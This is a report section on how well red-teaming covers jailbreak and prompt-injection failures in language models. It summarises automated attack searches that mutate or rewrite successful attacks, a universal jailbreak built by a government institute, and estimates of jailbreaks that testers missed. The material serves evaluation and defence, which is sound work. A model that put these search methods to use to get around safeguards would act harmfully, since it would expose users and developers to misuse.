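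*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure across a whole distribution of prompts, without access to the model's weights. The method converts random numbers into strings of tokens, keeps the strings that produce the most severe answers, makes small changes to those and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, the survivors of three stages represent a thousandth of the distribution. If 30% of them cross the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.0003. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

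This saving depends on smoothness, because the search stalls unless a small change to a severe prompt produces another severe prompt reasonably often. The tests covered overlong and repetitive answers, and nobody has shown that jailbreaks meet this condition. The estimates also varied greatly with the distribution of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates for real users.

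### Does a high coverage score mean a wide search?

An attacker can succeed more often while exploring fewer techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows this for prompt injection, using a taxonomy of 34 techniques divided into 132 sub-techniques. It compares a broad search, which writes an attack for every sub-technique and then reworks the failures, with a narrow search, which keeps rewriting one strong attack. With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, the broad search broke 42.9% of the scenarios using 31 techniques, while the narrow search broke 67.0% using 20.

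The broad search's score could be circular, because the system builds its attacks from the same taxonomy that later measures their variety. Damianakis and Psounis made three checks:

- Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack from its text alone, without knowing which system wrote it or which technique that system intended. A technique counted if at least two runs named it.
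- They compared the systems at an equal number of successes, since more successes tend to show more techniques.
- They measured the variety of the attacks with sentence embeddings, which do not depend on the taxonomy.

The broad search's lead is smaller after these checks. Across all successes, it used 31 techniques and the best rival used 22, but when the two were compared at 98 successes each, the figures were 22.9 and 20.4. In embedding variety, the broad search led only on scenarios that a standard attack had failed to break. Across all scenarios, the best rival matched it with one embedding model and beat it with another.

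Coverage-based red-teaming cannot find techniques that are missing from its taxonomy. A technique with no recorded success may still work on the model, because the search stopped at its first success in each scenario and so tried techniques late in the order less often.

Even a listed technique may need its own search. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could also have used that technique but evidently did not use it enough.

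Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working attacks form regions, one for each technique, with gaps that small edits rarely cross. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. The results fit the conjecture. The narrow search found 20 techniques in its first hundred attempts and no more after that, while the broad search had found 24 by then and 31 by the end. But the narrow search was instructed to keep the style of the original attack, so some of this difference is by design.

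*Jailbreak-Zero* requires many more successful attacks before it counts a category as covered. Hu and colleagues combine 14 safety policies with eight languages, which gives 112 combinations, and generate 10,000 attacks for each. A combination is covered if more than 1,000 distinct attacks succeed. Attacks are distinct if they share few pairs of adjacent words. This threshold prevents one lucky answer from marking a category as broken, but a model with zero coverage could still have up to 112,000 distinct working jailbreaks in the test.

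Hu and colleagues also report the number of topics and the similarity to real users' prompts, because improving one of the three scores can worsen another. An attacker can raise coverage by repeating one effective strategy, which reduces the number of topics, or by using phrases that real users would never write, which reduces similarity. They suggest using coverage when discovering risks, the number of topics when collecting training data, and similarity when estimating realistic failure rates.

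### When two searches find different jailbreaks

Comparing two searches gives some evidence of what both missed. Kapoor and colleagues ran two versions of TAP, the branching search that Munshi and colleagues also used. One version kept the candidate prompts that a judge rated most harmful, and the other kept those with the highest estimated probability of a harmful continuation. The table shows how often each version produced a jailbreak, as a share of paired runs. The last column is this report's own estimate.

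| Model | Both | Judge only | Probability only | Either | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 78.4% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 55.8% | 8.3% | 17.5% | 81.7% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 51.7% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 74.2% | 2% |

The estimate uses a method that ecologists apply to animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Let a be the share that both searches found, b and c the shares that only one found, and x the share that could have yielded a jailbreak but that both missed. If the searches are independent, the odds that the second one succeeds are the same whether or not the first one did. Then a/b = c/x, so

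x = b · c / a.

The less the successes of two searches overlap, the more both searches have probably missed. On Mistral, most successes overlapped, so the estimate of what was missed is small. On Qwen, the two searches together succeeded in 51.7% of runs, and the estimate suggests that another 12% could have succeeded.

These estimates are probably too low. Some requests are easy for any search, which increases the overlap and makes x look smaller. Both versions also used the same attacking model, so a, b and c all exclude any kind of jailbreak that this model never writes. The estimates could also be too high, because two runs of the same search would differ by chance. The main comparison has no repeated runs to control for this, so the gap between the two methods may be partly luck. The Llama percentages also fit 51 runs, although the paper gives 120.

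A run counts as a success in the table if it finds any jailbreak, so the union of 81.7% is not the share of all jailbreaks that the searches found. The searches could have missed thousands for a single request.

### What developers and the UK institute conclude from their tests

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, mostly describe how hard testers searched for jailbreaks, not what share of the input space they covered. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes repeating jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, and running new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate post, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview also describes tests on difficult requests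 from real use and human red-teamers.

The rise from 59% to 91.5% means the share of requests that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. This is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but how far it extends to new ones depends on how similar the tests were to the training data. Hu and colleagues warn that a model can improve on a fixed set by memorising it. Damianakis and Psounis quote a similar warning from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

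Anthropic reports in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. For the earlier Fable 5, Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* relays the claim that outside red-teamers and bug bounty hunters (who seek rewards for reporting flaws) spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

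Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at roughly three per 1,000 hours. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At that pace, 1,000 hours would have produced more than 160, so finding none in Fable 5 is informative if the testers were similarly skilled. But a public model soon faces far more than 1,000 hours of attacks. At the upper bound, 10,000 hours of equally skilled attacks would still yield about 30 universal jailbreaks.

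The institute's result also shows that a test can quickly go out of date. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A jailbreak can prove only that a system was vulnerable when it was tested, so confirming a repair requires a new test.

Results also depend on what counts as a failure. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Finding no universal or critical jailbreak does not rule out many narrower ones. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and found that both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the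 remaining failures came from attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A tester who used only the fixed methods would have reported almost no failures.

### Patching a prompt or patching a region

Developers use the jailbreaks they find to repair the model, and how much each repair achieves depends on how the failures are distributed across the input space. Suppose a jailbreak has 10,000 working variants and red-teamers find 50. Blocking only those 50 would stop an attacker who picks a variant at random just 0.5% of the time, but the model would still get a perfect score on a regression test that repeats the 50 prompts.

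Training on the 50 prompts can do much better if the model treats similar prompts alike, because fixing one failure would then also fix those near it. Xue and colleagues found that refusals learned from one set of prompts carried over almost fully to light paraphrases and less to loose ones. If failures are scattered, they can't be fixed in groups this way, and developers need defences that work without locating each failure, such as a filter on the model's answers.

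The prompts found also need to come from different regions, because training against attacks from one region can make a model more vulnerable in another. Damianakis and Psounis describe a prompt-injection study in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after attacks based on just two templates were added to a model's training. They also cite Anthropic's experience with early versions of Opus 5.5, where training the models to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. Hu and colleagues report that their method kept working on a model after safety training against the jailbreaks from a previous round.

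To check a regional patch, developers need new prompts from the same region that they did not use in training. A regression test on the original prompts cannot show how often new variants succeed. If 300 independent new variants all fail, the success rate for variants of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence.

A wide patch also blocks harmless prompts. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's classifiers because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and according to the model's system card, the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. The wider margin makes sense if the dangerous region's border is uncertain, but it makes the classifiers more likely to block users' harmless requests near that border.
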